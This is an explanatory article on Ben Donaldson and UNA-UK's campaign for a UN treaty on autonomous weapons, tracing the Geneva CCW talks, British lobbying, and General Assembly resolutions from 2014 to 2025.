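# Ben Donaldson and UNA-UK's campaign for a UN treaty on autonomous weapons

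## Ben Donaldson, UNA-UK and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Ben Donaldson is a campaigner and writer on arms control and United Nations reform. He was Head of Campaigns at the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a charity that lobbies the British government to support the UN. While there he worked for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them "killer robots". States have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a rule that lets any state block a decision. UNA-UK wanted Britain to back a treaty there and, if the Geneva talks stayed blocked, to support action elsewhere.

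The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the national coalition to which UNA-UK belongs, put its request to ministers in *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021). Donaldson and four others signed it on 3 December 2021 for the coalition's steering committee. They called for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a new protocol to an existing treaty that binds the states that join it. It would prohibit the development of weapons that can target people autonomously. It would also combine prohibitions with duties on armed forces to preserve "meaningful human control", the campaign's phrase for how far people must understand, limit and direct a weapon's use of force. Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest in this way is called a two-tier approach. Three years earlier, in *Killer robots*, Donaldson, Carver and Allde (2018) had argued more simply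 for a pre-emptive ban.

UNA-UK wanted the British government to do more than vote in favour. Its stated objective, in its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023), was for the government to support the creation of a treaty, take part in negotiating it and then join it.

Donaldson's known statements on autonomous weapons run from 2018 to December 2021. In those years he spoke for UNA-UK and represented it on the UK coalition's steering committee. Maiara Folly was the coalition's coordinator when she and Donaldson signed a letter to the Defence Secretary from the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020). His other long-running cause is how the UN chooses its Secretary-General. According to Just Security's *Ben Donaldson*, in 2014 he helped found the campaign for a fairer selection process now called 1 for 8 Billion. He was still briefing British parliamentarians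 in January 2026, according to 1 for 8 Billion.

The date Donaldson left UNA-UK is not public. UNA-UK quoted him as Head of Campaigns shortly before a June 2022 meeting in Vienna on nuclear weapons. By November 2023 it described him as an adviser, and its review of that year called him "our former Head of Campaigns" (UNA-UK, 2023). He has since worked as a consultant to NGOs, mostly on arms control and UN reform, and in 2025 UNA-UK credited him as an adviser to its nuclear disarmament programme. UNA-UK's statements on the diplomatic events of 2022 and 2023 do not name him, so without a departure date it is hard to tell whether he was involved in them.

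### UNA-UK's place in the coalition

UNA-UK dates from 1945 and takes no money from the UN. In 2018 it reported a following of 20,000 people, organised partly through local United Nations Associations. It had already campaigned on landmines and cluster munitions when it joined the global campaign on autonomous weapons at its start. NGOs formed that coalition in October 2012, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, and launched it in London in April 2013 with Human Rights Watch (2013) as its first coordinator. UNA-UK describes itself as a founding member and dates its own campaigning on autonomous weapons to 2013. The coalition has since grown to more than 270 organisations in 71 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

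The British chapter is much smaller. In September 2020, when UNA-UK filed a submission to a government defence review on behalf of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020), five organisations sat on the chapter's steering committee: UNA-UK, Amnesty International UK, the weapons-policy group Article 36, Drone Wars, and the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. According to the submission, members might not endorse every point in it, which is a reason not to attribute the coalition's statements to UNA-UK.

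UNA-UK's role in the chapter is to host the coordinator. The terms of the post give an idea of the campaign's size. UNA-UK's *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is recruiting a Coalition Coordinator* (2024) offered £16,800 for at least 48 days' work spread over the year, funded by the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. The coordinator was to work roughly two days a week, running the monthly meetings, recruiting new member groups, lobbying the political parties and helping with grant applications.

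With so little staff time, the campaign relied on methods that needed little of it, such as letters to ministers. In November 2020 Donaldson and ten other signatories wrote to Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, after the head of the armed forces, General Sir Nick Carter, had told Sky News that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. They contrasted this with the government's stated position that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, and asked whether the policy had changed. In a second letter a year later, the steering committee noted that ministers had replaced that position with a promise of "context-appropriate human involvement", and asked what that meant. The campaigners kept a cordial tone in both letters and welcomed parts of the government's work, and in the second they described a productive relationship with officials.

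Donaldson and his two co-authors ended their 2018 briefing paper by asking members, supporters and local associations to contact their MPs, and UNA-UK put campaigning tools online for them. The charity also signed a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which the Future of Life Institute, a US-based non-profit, organised among technology companies and researchers. UNA-UK hoped that such pressure would stigmatise the weapons and push governments to act.

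In the summer of 2021 the campaign gained more direct contact with Parliament by setting up an informal cross-party group of parliamentarians and their staff. It sends them briefings on British policy and news of the international talks. Members do not have to commit to a treaty. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* explains that they need only be concerned about growing autonomy in weapons. Ten parliamentarians agreed to be named, among them Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour Defence Secretary, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Oxford. Only one of the ten sat for the Conservatives, who were then in government.

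Through the group, the campaign gained people who could oblige ministers to answer questions. UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons* counts more than 20 parliamentary questions, ten oral interventions and three events over about two years. In November 2021 Lord Browne tabled an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have required a review of what AI in weapons meant for British forces. Peers used the campaign's analysis in the debate, and Browne then withdrew the amendment. These figures don't show whether ministers were persuaded, and the government still said no in 2022 when the Bishop of Oxford asked whether it would support a legal instrument containing prohibitions and regulations.

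### What counts as an autonomous weapons system

States had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons when Donaldson and his colleagues wrote in 2018, so the paper used one from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if it both selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It calls these the "critical functions". Selecting a target covers searching for it, detecting it, identifying it and tracking it. A drone that flies itself to a location but fires only at targets its operator has picked out is not autonomous under this definition.

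Israel Aerospace Industries' Harop is a borderline case of an autonomous weapon. It is a cross between a drone and a missile, and it can circle over an area until it finds a target, then destroy it. Donaldson and colleagues quote the manufacturer's claim that the Harop "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets", but cautiously list it among existing weapons with autonomous elements. The caution is sensible because an operator can also choose the target, so whether the Harop meets the definition depends on how its crew uses it.

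In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system more narrowly, as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent". A Harop can find and hit a radar without understanding its commander's intentions, so a weapon could meet the ICRC's test and still fall well short of the British one. The government's assurance that it had no plans for fully autonomous weapons was therefore less informative than it sounded. In April 2018 a parliamentary committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The government replied in June that it had no plans to change it.

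People can keep meaningful control of a weapon without approving every shot. A missile-defence system may fire on incoming rockets faster than anyone could authorise it, and the UK campaign accepts that people can still exercise control by setting limits beforehand on where the system operates, for how long, and against what kinds of target. In the 2020 letter to the Defence Secretary, the signatories asked for binding duties on these points. They worried that Britain's idea of human control relied too much on the design stage and too little on decisions in the field.

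International humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. The British government held that these rules were sufficient for autonomous weapons, and Donaldson set out to change that position.

### How the two forums decide

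The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in force since 1983. The CCW is a framework convention whose main text contains general provisions. Separate protocols, which states accept individually, ban or restrict particular types of weapon. Donaldson and his colleagues counted 125 parties and five protocols in 2018. Campaigners on autonomous weapons like to cite the fourth protocol, the 1995 one on blinding laser weapons, because states agreed it before the technology had fully developed.

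A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would have to pass through several stages. The parties first ask a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, to discuss the subject and recommend a next step. They consider its report at their annual meeting or at a Review Conference, normally held every five years; the sixth conference took place in December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026. There they can tell the group to continue its discussions or give it a negotiating mandate, a formal decision instructing states to negotiate an agreement. If negotiators produce a text, the parties still have to adopt it, and each state then chooses whether to join.

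The CCW works by consensus at every stage. A proposal passes without a vote unless a party objects, so one state can block the expert group's report, the mandate or the finished text. An objection prevents willing states from writing rules for themselves in that forum. The objector has little need of this power to protect itself from new obligations, since no state has to accept a protocol it dislikes.

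The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority vote, or by two-thirds on questions that the UN Charter treats as important. Each of the 193 UN members has one vote. Disarmament proposals go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where every member can also vote. Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons there on 29 October 2026. Such resolutions are not legally binding, so even states that vote in favour have no legal duty to change their weapons or doctrine.

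A majority in the Assembly can, however, convene negotiations and create a treaty even if powerful states object. No single government can prevent this, but the treaty binds only the states that choose to join. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came about this way in 2017, and Amnesty International UK (2020) cited it to student activists as evidence that a ban on killer robots was achievable. Donaldson (2023), reporting from a meeting of that treaty's members in New York, counted 93 signatories and noted that Britain, a nuclear-armed state, had again stayed away.

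### The Geneva talks, 2014 to 2018

The CCW parties held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014, then agreed in 2016 to set up the expert group, which first met in November 2017. UNA-UK reported that at the group's April 2018 session the "vast majority" of the 82 countries present wanted to begin work the following year on a legally binding instrument, against opposition from France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only 26 states had endorsed an outright ban, but many more would have accepted negotiations on some kind of new law. The group met again in the week of 27 August, this time with 88 states. Most of them called for negotiations, according to Donaldson and his colleagues, but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed a treaty. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* records that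 these five also opposed any political declaration or other new measure. Britain, less categorical, circulated a paper on human control that other delegations found useful, but said that it was "not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate". The meeting ran into an unscheduled sixth day before the delegates approved their report at 1.15 in the morning. The report's only recommendation was that the group should continue exploring options.

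## Donaldson's case for a treaty, and for another forum if Geneva stays blocked

Donaldson, Carver and Allde published their briefing paper in September 2018, a few weeks after that session. The CCW parties were due to decide the expert group's next task in November. The three wanted Britain to support negotiations, and they proposed no other forum. A year earlier, UNA-UK had hoped for a decision to negotiate, so that work on a treaty could start in 2018.

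### The 2018 argument for a ban

Donaldson and his colleagues began with international humanitarian law. To tell civilians from fighters, a soldier often has to interpret behaviour to judge, for example, whether someone is surrendering or whether a person without a uniform is taking part in the fighting. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive is no easier, because the expected losses and the military advantage both change during the battle. Donaldson's group doubted that machines could make such judgements. They saw a strong risk that engineers would build weapons able to kill by themselves before anyone could build software to decide whether they should, and that this would lead to more war crimes.

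Their conclusion was firmer than their evidence. Partway through they called it "unclear" how far a machine could make these judgements, but they ended by citing the "apparent inability" of killer robots to comply with the law, without describing any tests in between. The difficulty also depends on how an army uses the weapon. A system that shoots down missiles over open sea rarely has to tell a civilian from a soldier, while a drone hunting for fighters in a town has to do so constantly. The argument is therefore a good reason to restrict what these weapons target and where they are used, but a weaker reason to ban every weapon that selects and attacks its own targets. The British coalition later moved in this direction. By September 2020 the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was asking for a two-tier treaty that would prohibit systems that target people and systems that people cannot meaningfully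 control.

The authors next asked who would be held responsible if an autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully. The commander who deployed it, the programmer who wrote its software and whoever supplied its targeting data could each blame the others, and all might escape justice. The problem is real, because prosecutors normally have to prove that a defendant intended a war crime or at least knew of the risk, and a commander with good reason to trust the weapon may have done neither. However, the state that used it would still be answerable under international law, and governments could narrow the gap in individual responsibility by making a named commander responsible for each deployment. That would require new rules but not a ban. The authors also worried that commanders would give robots tasks that soldiers would hesitate to carry out, and clearer rules on responsibility would not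 fully remove that temptation.

To show that states can ban a weapon in advance, Donaldson and his co-authors pointed to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Lasers, like autonomy, have many uses, but the negotiators were able to separate the banned weapon from the wider technology by its intended purpose. The protocol prohibits only laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol exempts blindness that results incidentally from other military uses.

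Autonomy is harder to isolate, because whether a weapon like the Harop is autonomous depends on how its crew uses it, and an inspector could not determine that by looking at the weapon. A ban on weapons designed to target people comes closer to the laser model because it defines the weapons by their purpose, but a drone built to destroy vehicles also kills the people inside them.

Armies also gave up little in the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, since few depended on them. By 2018 they had much more at stake in autonomy. The authors cited a count of 381 military systems with autonomous features, 175 of them weapons, and a US request for $9.39 billion for unmanned systems and related technology in the 2019 budget. They credited earlier bans with reducing the use of weapons by stigmatising them, but this is hard to show for blinding lasers, because hardly anyone had used them before the ban.

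The consensus rule worked for the laser protocol. The CCW parties agreed the protocol at their first Review Conference, and both Russia and the United States later joined it. It therefore supported Donaldson's 2018 case for a negotiating mandate in Geneva, but not the case for moving to another forum.

He and his co-authors had some reason to think the Geneva talks could still produce a treaty. The European Parliament had just called for negotiations on a ban, and China had broken with the other permanent members of the Security Council by supporting one. But China's support was limited. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, reported that China wanted a definition so narrow that the ban would not cover much of the AI-enabled equipment it was developing.

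### From a Geneva mandate to a treaty by any route

The November 2018 meeting produced no negotiating mandate. The parties scheduled two more sessions of talks for March and August 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries Including the US and Russia Hamper Discussions to Ban* (2018). In March 2019 Donaldson told the Guardian that a handful of countries, including Britain, were blocking progress. He was criticising those governments more than the forum, since the CCW could still produce a treaty if they changed their minds.

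By September 2020 the British coalition had suggested that Britain could help a group of states pursue a ban either through the CCW or "through a separate process" like those that had produced the landmine and cluster-munition treaties. The coalition made this suggestion in a submission to the defence review, which UNA-UK filed on its behalf and which does not carry Donaldson's name.

Two months later Donaldson signed the letter to Ben Wallace, which Article 36 published. The signatories said they would keep working with states "to prepare for formal negotiations", but did not say where these should take place. Much of the letter was about the substance of British policy. The government had claimed that automating parts of targeting could have humanitarian benefits, and the signatories asked what examples or experience supported this. They were willing to see states compile good practice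 on human control, provided that this led to new rules and did not replace them.

The government replied that the CCW was the right forum, and UNA-UK responded by urging ministers to plan for the possibility that the talks would fail. The charity pointed out that Britain had at first disagreed with moving the landmine and cluster-munition talks out of the UN system, but later signed both treaties. This response did not name Donaldson either.

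By the time Donaldson signed the letter of 3 December 2021, the case for a treaty had changed too. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots now led with a moral objection to "reducing people to objects to be sensed and killed or injured by machines". The signatories applied this to police forces as well as armies. Better technology would weaken the 2018 argument about distinguishing civilians from fighters, but not this objection. A sceptic could point out that an artillery crew often knows nothing about the people its shells will hit, yet few governments regard artillery as an affront to human dignity. The signatories needed to explain why it matters morally that a person chose the target, but in their two-page letter they mostly just asserted that it does.

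The signatories' moral objection helps to explain why they asked for a two-tier treaty. If the objection is to machines targeting people, states can meet it by banning the systems that do this and allowing others under human control. The signatories also argued on legal grounds that no one could ensure that systems targeting people would distinguish civilians from fighters.

They asked Britain to call for a treaty at the Review Conference later that month, and saw an opportunity in the expert group's draft report, which proposed a new group to "negotiate and adopt by consensus an instrument". They also asked Britain to work with other countries towards a treaty whatever the conference decided. They did not ask Britain to leave the CCW, nor did they say what should replace it. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021), published two days before, presented a starker choice between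 approving a negotiating mandate and leaving the CCW to negotiate elsewhere.

Even the mandate the campaigners favoured would have kept the consensus rule, so Russia or the United States could have let negotiations begin, taken part for years and then blocked the finished text. A fallback was therefore worth having even if the Review Conference went well.

### The failed Review Conference of December 2021

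The expert group did not adopt the proposal for a negotiating group at its last meeting, and on 8 December it finished its report without any recommendation on future work. According to UNA-UK's *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern*, a small group of states including Britain, India, Russia and the United States had used the consensus rule to block progress. UNA-UK remained hopeful about the Review Conference the following week, but said that if it failed, the states that wanted a treaty would have to consider an "alternative pathway".

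The conference ran from 13 to 17 December. Most countries wanted to negotiate a legally binding instrument, but a few military powers objected. The delegates settled for instructing the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). Kahn reported that the American representative called this "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled out no particular outcome. Campaigners disliked that openness because the group could keep talking without having to produce a treaty.

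Donaldson told the news agency In Depth News on 18 December that the outcome was "tone deaf" to appeals from most governments, the technology industry and the UN Secretary-General (Deen, *US, Russia Stall Attempts to Ban Killer Robots*). He said that the countries developing the weapons were the ones blocking new rules, and that the UN body had nothing to show for eight years of discussions. "The limits of the CCW as a forum have been laid bare," he said. He expected the majority of governments to start work on a new treaty in 2022, and cited the landmine and cluster-munition treaties as evidence that states could make progress outside the UN.

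UNA-UK reproduced his comment in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges*, below a press release from the global coalition. The coalition used stronger language than he did, accusing a minority of holding the majority "hostage" and saying that an external process now looked like "the only pathway forward".

Donaldson exaggerated when he said that the CCW had nothing to show. In 2019 its parties had endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. But the principles are not binding, so he was right that eight years of talks had produced no new law. His "majority" was also narrow at best. The coalition counted 68 states in favour of a legal instrument, which was only a little over half of the CCW's roughly 125 parties even if all 68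 belonged to it.

His argument about the consensus rule was stronger. Governments that are investing in a weapon have a reason to resist limits on it, and in the CCW any one of them can block those limits. If the talks moved, these governments would lose their veto but could still stay out, as defenders of Geneva emphasize. Donaldson was counting on their concern for their reputations, and said the blocking states would have to ask themselves which side of history they wanted to be on.

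A new forum could also cover more uses of the weapons. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International told Kahn that police use falls outside the CCW's remit, so a protocol agreed in Geneva could not have achieved everything sought in the letter Donaldson had signed two weeks earlier.

### Four treaties negotiated elsewhere

Donaldson named two precedents, both negotiated by willing states outside the UN. The General Assembly offered another route, within the UN, and had already produced the Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear ban treaty. Coyle mentioned this option in December 2021, but Donaldson did not mention it in his comment.

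| Treaty | Who convened the talks | Time from launch to agreed text | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada | October 1996 to September 1997 | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Norway | February 2007 to May 2008 | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Arms Trade Treaty | General Assembly | December 2006 to April 2013 | India and Russia; the United States signed but never ratified |
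| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | General Assembly | December 2016 to July 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The cluster-munition talks most closely resemble what happened in 2021. At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2006, the parties adopted a weak British proposal because it was the only one with consensus, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The United States said it was the only proposal it could "live with", while Norway and Mexico thought it inadequate. Norway then invited interested governments to Oslo, where 46 of them agreed in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Canada had done much the same on landmines after the CCW parties tightened their rules in 1996 without banning them.

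Both processes depended on a government willing to host and pay for them. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who spoke for Stop Killer Robots, told Kahn that the cost might run into millions of dollars. Campaigners were hopeful about Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Norway, which had all recently made encouraging statements. In Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*, Coyle called on committed states to lead an external process, but no government had yet offered to convene one.

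The Arms Trade Treaty took much longer, partly because its negotiators also worked by consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at the end of the final conference in March 2013. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. This is an encouraging precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because it shows that states can rescue a blocked text without starting again. But the Arms Trade Treaty's negotiators already had a nearly finished text, and in 2021 the CCW parties had not begun to negotiate one.

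The nuclear ban treaty shows how quickly a majority of states can work when it does not need the consent of those that own the weapons. Britain's record suggests that its initial opposition to a forum does not reliably predict what it will do later. It eventually joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, which it was prepared to give up, but has stayed out of the nuclear treaty.

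Treaties can change the behaviour of countries that do not join them. Many manufacturers stopped making landmines after the ban, and in 2014 the United States promised not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula. But such effects are fragile. The Trump administration dropped the American restriction in 2020, and in 2025 five European members of the landmine treaty, all bordering Russia, gave notice that they would leave.

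Robert Trager, an international relations scholar who attended the 2021 talks for the Center for the Governance of AI, doubted that these precedents would apply to autonomous weapons. He told Kahn that governments knew what landmines and cluster munitions could do when they gave them up, but did not know this about autonomous weapons. He also thought countries would be reluctant to renounce a weapon they expected an adversary to acquire. The first point exposes a tension in Donaldson's case, because in 2018 he wanted a ban before the technology matured, whereas the landmine and cluster-munition treaties followed decades of use and well-documented civilian casualties. Blinding lasers are the better precedent for acting early, but states banned them by consensus within the CCW.

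### After 2021

Donaldson's forecast for 2022 was wrong. States issued a joint statement at the General Assembly that year but did not open treaty negotiations. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) described the CCW as still pre-eminent, although other processes were gaining ground. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) was again asking governments to support a mandate for a CCW protocol, with another procedural option in reserve if consensus failed.

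Donaldson returned to the subject briefly in January 2024. In *The UN Summit of the Future is crunch time for António Guterres*, Barker and Donaldson (2024) suggested that world leaders could use the summit that September to support a new treaty on AI in warfare. They also wanted the summit's final document to endorse principles such as a ban on machines autonomously targeting people, the central demand of the 2021 letter. They did not say where states should negotiate the treaty.

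All 193 UN members had to agree on the summit's document, so this was another appeal to consensus. Barker and Donaldson thought diplomats too often confused consensus with unanimity, and argued that consensus "must be forged, not found". Between June and November, Donaldson (2026) posted news items for 1 for 8 Billion about the choice of the next Secretary-General, and these do not mention autonomous weapons.

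## What the General Assembly has done, from the 2022 joint statement to the 2026 vote

### The joint statement of October 2022

Ten months after the failed Review Conference, 70 states, including Britain, endorsed a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly. Austria coordinated the statement, and no larger cross-regional group had yet made one on the subject. UNA-UK and its campaign partners had urged the British government to join, and UNA-UK welcomed the decision in *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action*.

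States do not vote on a joint statement, and endorsing one creates no legal duty. The 70 states that endorsed the 2022 statement committed to working towards internationally agreed rules and limits. They also recognised growing agreement on the two-tier approach, which UNA-UK supported. UNA-UK says this approach would include a legally binding ban on weapons that armed forces cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law.

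Britain could endorse all of this without changing its policy, because recognising that states increasingly agree on an approach does not commit a government to negotiating it. In the same year, ministers refused to support a legal instrument when the Bishop of Oxford asked them to. The ban was also narrower than the one the UK campaign wanted. It covered weapons that cannot comply with the law, which armies already have a duty not to use, whereas the campaign was asking states to give up every system that targets people.

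### UNA-UK's lobbying in 2023

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a two-tier treaty by 2026. On 5 October he repeated the appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. Six days later Austria submitted a draft resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee. It was the first on the subject to come before the Assembly.

Stop Killer Robots argued for the resolution in *5 Reasons Why a Resolution at the UNGA is Vital for Progress*, a brief that WILPF UK, a member of the British chapter, also published. The coalition said that states in the CCW had concentrated on armed conflict and humanitarian law and had largely overlooked ethics, proliferation and international security, and that states from every region could contribute in the Assembly. These are good reasons to discuss the weapons in New York, but they do not depend on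 the CCW's consensus rule, on which Donaldson's case for another forum had largely rested. The coalition did not mention that rule, and it presented the resolution as a complement to the Geneva talks.

UNA-UK joined British human rights organisations in writing to James Cleverly, then Foreign Secretary. In the version UNA-UK published as its *Open Letter*, they urged Britain to support and co-sponsor the resolution, and to treat the vote as a chance to respond to Guterres's deadline. They reminded Cleverly of the government's ambition to be "at the forefront of global regulation on technology", and said it had to act through the Assembly, "where all states are represented".

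The Foreign Office replied that Britain was "considering the resolution seriously" and had discussed the wording with the co-sponsors. It welcomed the draft's recognition of progress in the CCW and maintained that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. A few days before the vote, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots answered in a statement that appears in UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks*. The campaign called the government's failure to state a position "incredible and grossly inadequate", and said that pointing again to the deadlocked CCW was "a position without credibility". The statement was much sharper than the letters Donaldson had signed in 2020 and 2021. The campaigners had also noticed that the government left out the 2022 joint statement, which Britain had endorsed.

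### The first resolution

The First Committee approved the resolution on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* does not list Britain among Austria's 42 co-sponsors.

Britain backed the text. The official record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) shows that Britain voted to keep paragraphs Russia opposed, and Human Rights Watch did not list it among the states that voted against the text or abstained in December. UNA-UK therefore got the British vote it had asked for, but not the co-sponsorship.

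The lobbying's contribution is hard to judge, because governments that opposed a treaty could easily vote for this resolution, which did not call for negotiations. The United States supported it while telling the committee that the time was not right to negotiate a legally binding instrument and that it rejected any process parallel to the CCW. In the resolution, states asked Guterres to gather the views of governments and others and report by September 2024, and they put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's provisional agenda for the following year. The 164 votes are therefore a poor measure of support for a treaty, which Human Rights Watch put at more than 100 countries.

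Some supporters shared the campaign's moral objection. Egypt told the committee that an algorithm "must not be in full control" of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Russia voted against the resolution because it saw the text as an attempt to move the subject out of the expert group, but it also said it opposed any treaty on these weapons. Iran abstained, complaining among other things that the draft did not define the weapons.

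The committee vote shows how much the choice of forum matters. The Assembly doesn't count abstentions when it calculates a majority. On 1 November, 164 states voted for the resolution and five voted against, so it needed 85 votes to pass. To defeat it, Russia and the other four opponents would have had to persuade 80 of its supporters to vote no.

On 17 November, just over two weeks after the committee vote, the CCW parties gave the expert group up to 20 days over the next two years to work out, by consensus, the "elements of an instrument". They left open whether the instrument would be binding and did not tell the group to negotiate it. Russia could have blocked a stronger mandate on its own, because the CCW parties also decide by consensus.

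### The Secretary-General's report

The UN released Guterres's report, dated 1 July 2024, in August. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), which sent one of the submissions, the report draws on 58 from more than 73 countries, some of which wrote jointly, and 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. The introduction, which WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reprints for students, describes a consolidated summary "without prejudice to their individual positions". The report covers definitions, the weapons' risks and potential benefits, the talks so far and possible next steps, and ends with Guterres's own conclusions.

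Many of the contributors were frustrated with the expert group. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, reported that governments and NGOs complained that it had made no notable progress after years of talks, and that some thought it had neglected the ethics of letting machines take human lives. Russia, however, had told the First Committee in 2023 that the group was working successfully and that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. Russia and Britain considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, whereas Guterres wanted a new treaty.

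By collecting these views, Guterres let every UN member, including those outside the CCW, put its position on record. He could not settle the disagreements or convene negotiations himself, so supporters of a treaty needed another resolution.

### The second resolution and the New York consultations

Austria introduced a resolution on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2024. The First Committee approved it on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 2 December as resolution 79/62, by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The states agreed to hold two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025 to consider Guterres's report in a way that supported the expert group's work.

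Supporters of a treaty had wanted more. Human Rights Watch wrote that the resolution contained no negotiating mandate because a small number of states, notably the United States, had vigorously opposed one. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* blamed a few "highly-militarised states" for reducing the resolution's scope and called the result extremely disappointing.

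This complicates Donaldson's argument for working outside the CCW, because taking away a powerful state's ability to block a decision does not make other governments willing to override it. The United States had one vote among 193 and no veto, yet its objections shaped the text. The sponsors could have kept a negotiating mandate in the draft and tried to win the vote. They seem to have preferred a weaker resolution that almost everyone could accept, and the United States did not vote against it or abstain.

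The sponsors were not trying to replace the Geneva talks. Alexander Kmentt, the head of disarmament at the Austrian foreign ministry, told Klare that he regretted the two-day limit and the lack of a clearer focus on regulation. He wanted the expert group to start negotiating a binding instrument "as soon as possible", and thought debate in the Assembly could create momentum for that.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine were among the 15 countries that abstained. All six are near Russia, and several were about to leave the landmine treaty or considering leaving, so they may have been wary of new limits on their own defences. A year later, only Poland among them still abstained.

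The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen that had not joined the CCW and so had no part in its decisions. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said, "The risks are global and so must be the response." Attendance was only slightly higher than at the expert group's August 2018 session, which drew 88 states, but the countries present were different.

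At the informal consultations, Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland argued that autonomous weapons threatened the right to life, which applies in policing as well as in war. Austria, Costa Rica and others asked who would be legally responsible for unlawful killings, as Donaldson and his co-authors had done in 2018. Guterres and Spoljaric again called for a treaty by 2026. Many states supported a treaty, but they could not decide to negotiate one at informal consultations.

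### The third and fourth resolutions

In 2025 the sponsors shifted their focus back to the CCW talks in Geneva. The General Assembly's resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It arranged no further meetings in New York and merely encouraged "further exchanges". It noted that Guterres wanted negotiations to begin, but left out his 2026 deadline and added his remark that the work in the CCW was moving in the right direction.

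He had some grounds for saying so, since 42 states had told the expert group in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from its draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the coalition was disappointed that the Assembly had again failed to launch negotiations.

The First Committee approved the resolution on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain did not oppose the resolution or abstain.

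The Assembly also voted on individual paragraphs, which gives a better idea of how many states supported negotiations. It kept the paragraph that mentions them by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The resolution as a whole received 26 more votes, but much of the difference comes from turnout, because 177 states took part in the final vote and 157 in this one. A fairer comparison is with the vote on the opening paragraph, a general call for an inclusive approach, in which 157 states also took part and 147 voted in favour, with none against. By that comparison, mentioning future negotiations lost the sponsors only nine votes.

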